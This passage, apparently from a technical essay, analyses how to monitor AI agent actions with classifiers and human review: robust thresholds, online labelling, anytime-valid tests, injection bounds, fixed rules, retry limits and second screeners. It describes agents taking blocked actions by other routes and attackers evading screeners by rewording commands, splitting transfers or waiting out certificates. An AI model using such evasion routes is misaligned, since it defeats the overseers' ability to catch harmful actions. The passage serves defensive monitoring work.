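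That requirement probably won't go away. Klivans, Patel and colleagues (2026) proved in *Equivalence of Coarse and Fine-Grained Models for Learning with Distribution Shift* that, without assumptions about the training data, an efficient method for rejecting whole batches could be turned into an efficient method for rejecting single outputs. Researchers already had strong reasons to think that rejecting single outputs is intractable without such assumptions, even for linear classifiers. For linear classifiers, the paper gets around this by letting the learner choose examples and request labels for them before it sees the new outputs. A company could do this by having reviewers judge invented actions.

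### Certificates against bounded changes

Researchers studying adversarial examples often assume that the attacker starts from an ordinary input and can change it only slightly, for instance by adjusting each pixel of an image a little. Robust versions of conformal prediction use this limit to protect a threshold. If no permitted change can lower a failure's score by more than Δ, the company can lower the threshold by Δ. The new threshold then catches every changed failure that the original threshold would have caught before the change.

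Lowering the threshold also sends more harmless actions to review. In the running example, 16,000 passed actions scored just below the threshold. If Δ covers that band, the screener flags 20,000 actions a day, four times the company's review capacity. The guarantee is still an average over ordinary failures, and it does nothing about the five daily misses, which an attacker can copy unchanged.

For most AI outputs, no measure of distance matches what an attacker can do. Changing one character in a file path can redirect a deletion from a test folder to a customer's data. Rewriting the same command in another programming language changes almost every character but leaves the harm the same. Even for images, it can be wrong to assume that attackers make only small changes. Goldwasser and colleagues cite a study which found that people evading filters for explicit pictures used obvious distortions,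 such as a large coloured rectangle over part of the image. Assuming a limit on the size of changes is more reasonable for a number in a fixed field, such as a payment amount.

### Buying labels during deployment

Online methods keep learning after deployment, so nobody has to predict what the failures will look like. The method of Skalse and colleagues sends a random sample of cases to review and uses the labels to adjust its threshold. Its guarantee holds for any sequence of cases fixed in advance, even one chosen by an adversary who knows the classifier and the algorithm. It doesn't cover an agent that changes its next attempt after a refusal.

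Skalse and colleagues tested the method on harmful and harmless prompts, using a classifier that had to choose between "safe" and 13 kinds of risk. They trained it on ordinary prompts, and its accuracy fell from 79% to 59% on prompts rewritten to evade safeguards. The method returns a set of possible labels. With labels for about 5% of the rewritten prompts, its sets included the correct label more often than guaranteed. In one setting the guarantee works out to only 48%, while the actual rate was 72%. The sets contained about three labels on average, so a company that reviewed every output whose set included a risk would probably have to review a large share of its outputs.

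They also prove that choosing which cases to label can't give a better worst-case guarantee than labelling random cases at a fixed rate. The method's protection against an adversary comes from random sampling, as it does with audits.

Ordinary certificates require the company to fix the sample size before it looks at the results. *Anytime-valid* methods remove this requirement. Khosravi and Huo use one to limit the error rate among released outputs. To apply one to recall, the company could start with a score of 1, then multiply it by 1.025 whenever the screener catches a failure and by 0.525 whenever the screener misses one. If the screener has at least a 5% chance of missing each failure, the score can't rise on average, and the probability that it ever reaches 20 is at most 5%. The company can therefore check after every failure and stop when the score reaches 20. With no misses, this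 takes 122 catches, compared with 59 for a test with a fixed sample size. Each miss cancels about 26 catches.

A score of 20 is evidence that the miss rate was below 5% for at least part of the time. It doesn't rule out a later change, so an attacker could wait for the certificate before starting the attack. Khosravi and Huo's guarantee for released outputs includes an allowance for such changes.

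The tests used medical and mathematics questions in 16 adversarial settings, with ten runs each. The method never exceeded its error limit in the 160 runs, while adaptive conformal inference exceeded it in 135. But the method released nothing in nine of the 16 settings, although the paper's summary states that it kept releasing outputs in all of them. In triage, every output in those nine settings would go to review. The attack also changed only the order of the questions and included no new ones written to exploit the model's weaknesses.

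Theoretical work on *adversarial injections* shows how much an operator gains from knowing what ordinary outputs look like. An adversary inserts any number of cases into a stream of ordinary ones, and for each case the learner predicts a label or abstains. Every wrong prediction counts as a mistake, but abstaining counts against the learner only if the case was ordinary. Blanchard, Edelman and colleagues (2026), in *Tight Mistake-Abstention Tradeoffs for Sequential Prediction under Adversarial Injections*, give a method for a known distribution of ordinary cases. Over *T* cases and for any β above zero, it guarantees

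mistakes ≤ *v* × ln(1 + β) / ln(4/3),

expected needless abstentions ≤ 2*T*/β.

For a linear classifier with ten features and β = 100, a month of 3 million actions produces at most 176 mistakes and 60,000 needless reviews, or 2,000 a day. This bound holds even if the adversary reacts to every decision.

The result is much worse when the distribution is unknown. In *Reliable Abstention under Adversarial Injections*, Edelman and Goel (2026) proved that an adversary can force the total number of mistakes and needless abstentions to grow like √*T*, even for a very simple type of classifier. The adversary does this by making many stretches of the stream look alike when only one of them is ordinary. Blanchard and colleagues then found the exact trade-off for an adversary who fixes the injections in advance. If mistakes grow like *T*^*a*, needless abstentions must grow like *v* × *T*^(1 − *a*) in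 the worst case. In the same example, ignoring constants, this could mean about 1,700 mistakes and 19,000 needless reviews a month. Reducing the mistakes to about 40 a month would require 26,000 needless reviews a day.

A company can't apply these bounds directly to triage. The learner normally sees the correct label after every case, and in the one version with missing labels, it doesn't see the label when it abstains. In triage, the company sees the label only if it reviews the output. The bounds also don't count reviews of injected cases, so they don't prevent flooding.

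### Fixed rules, retry limits and second screeners

A fixed rule that sends every irreversible action to review guarantees 100% recall for those actions, however an attacker words them. As calculated earlier, this would take about a fifth of the slots for flagged actions. The reviewers still have to recognise the failures, and most of the testers in Anthropic's experiment didn't.

The company should enforce the rule where the action takes effect. For example, the payment system can refuse any transfer that a reviewer hasn't approved. A rule that looks for certain commands in the agent's text is much weaker, because the agent may find another way to take the same action, as it often did in Ji and colleagues' test of Claude Code. An attacker can split one large transfer into many small ones, so the rule should also limit each recipient's daily total.

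Retry limits protect against an adversary who is still searching for an output the classifier misses, but not against one who already knows such an output and needs only one try. The limits also have to count attempts at the same goal across sessions and accounts, or the adversary can reset the count by starting a new session or switching accounts.

Counting every flag against the limit would interrupt many harmless sessions. At the running example's false positive rate of 3.9%, a harmless session of 50 actions has an 86% chance of at least one flag and a 31% chance of at least three, if the flags are independent. The company can avoid most of these interruptions by counting only the flags that a reviewer confirms as failures, but the agent must then wait for each verdict before it tries again.

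A second screener can catch failures that an adversary chose to get past the first. Leong tested this with prompts altered to evade one safety classifier. Of the 49 prompts that this classifier scored as safe, a second classifier that the attack hadn't targeted flagged 37, and the best alternative flagged 46. For 37 of 49, the Clopper-Pearson lower bound on recall is only about 63%. In another experiment, an attacker with access to both classifiers targeted both and evaded them on 11 of 20 prompts.

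The second screener should therefore have different training data and inputs from the first. For example, one screener could check the agent's commands and the other the resulting changes to files and accounts. Hiding the second screener's verdicts from the agent also helps, because the agent can't adapt to refusals it can't observe. This is easiest when the second screener runs after the action and only alerts the reviewers, but that is too late to stop irreversible actions.
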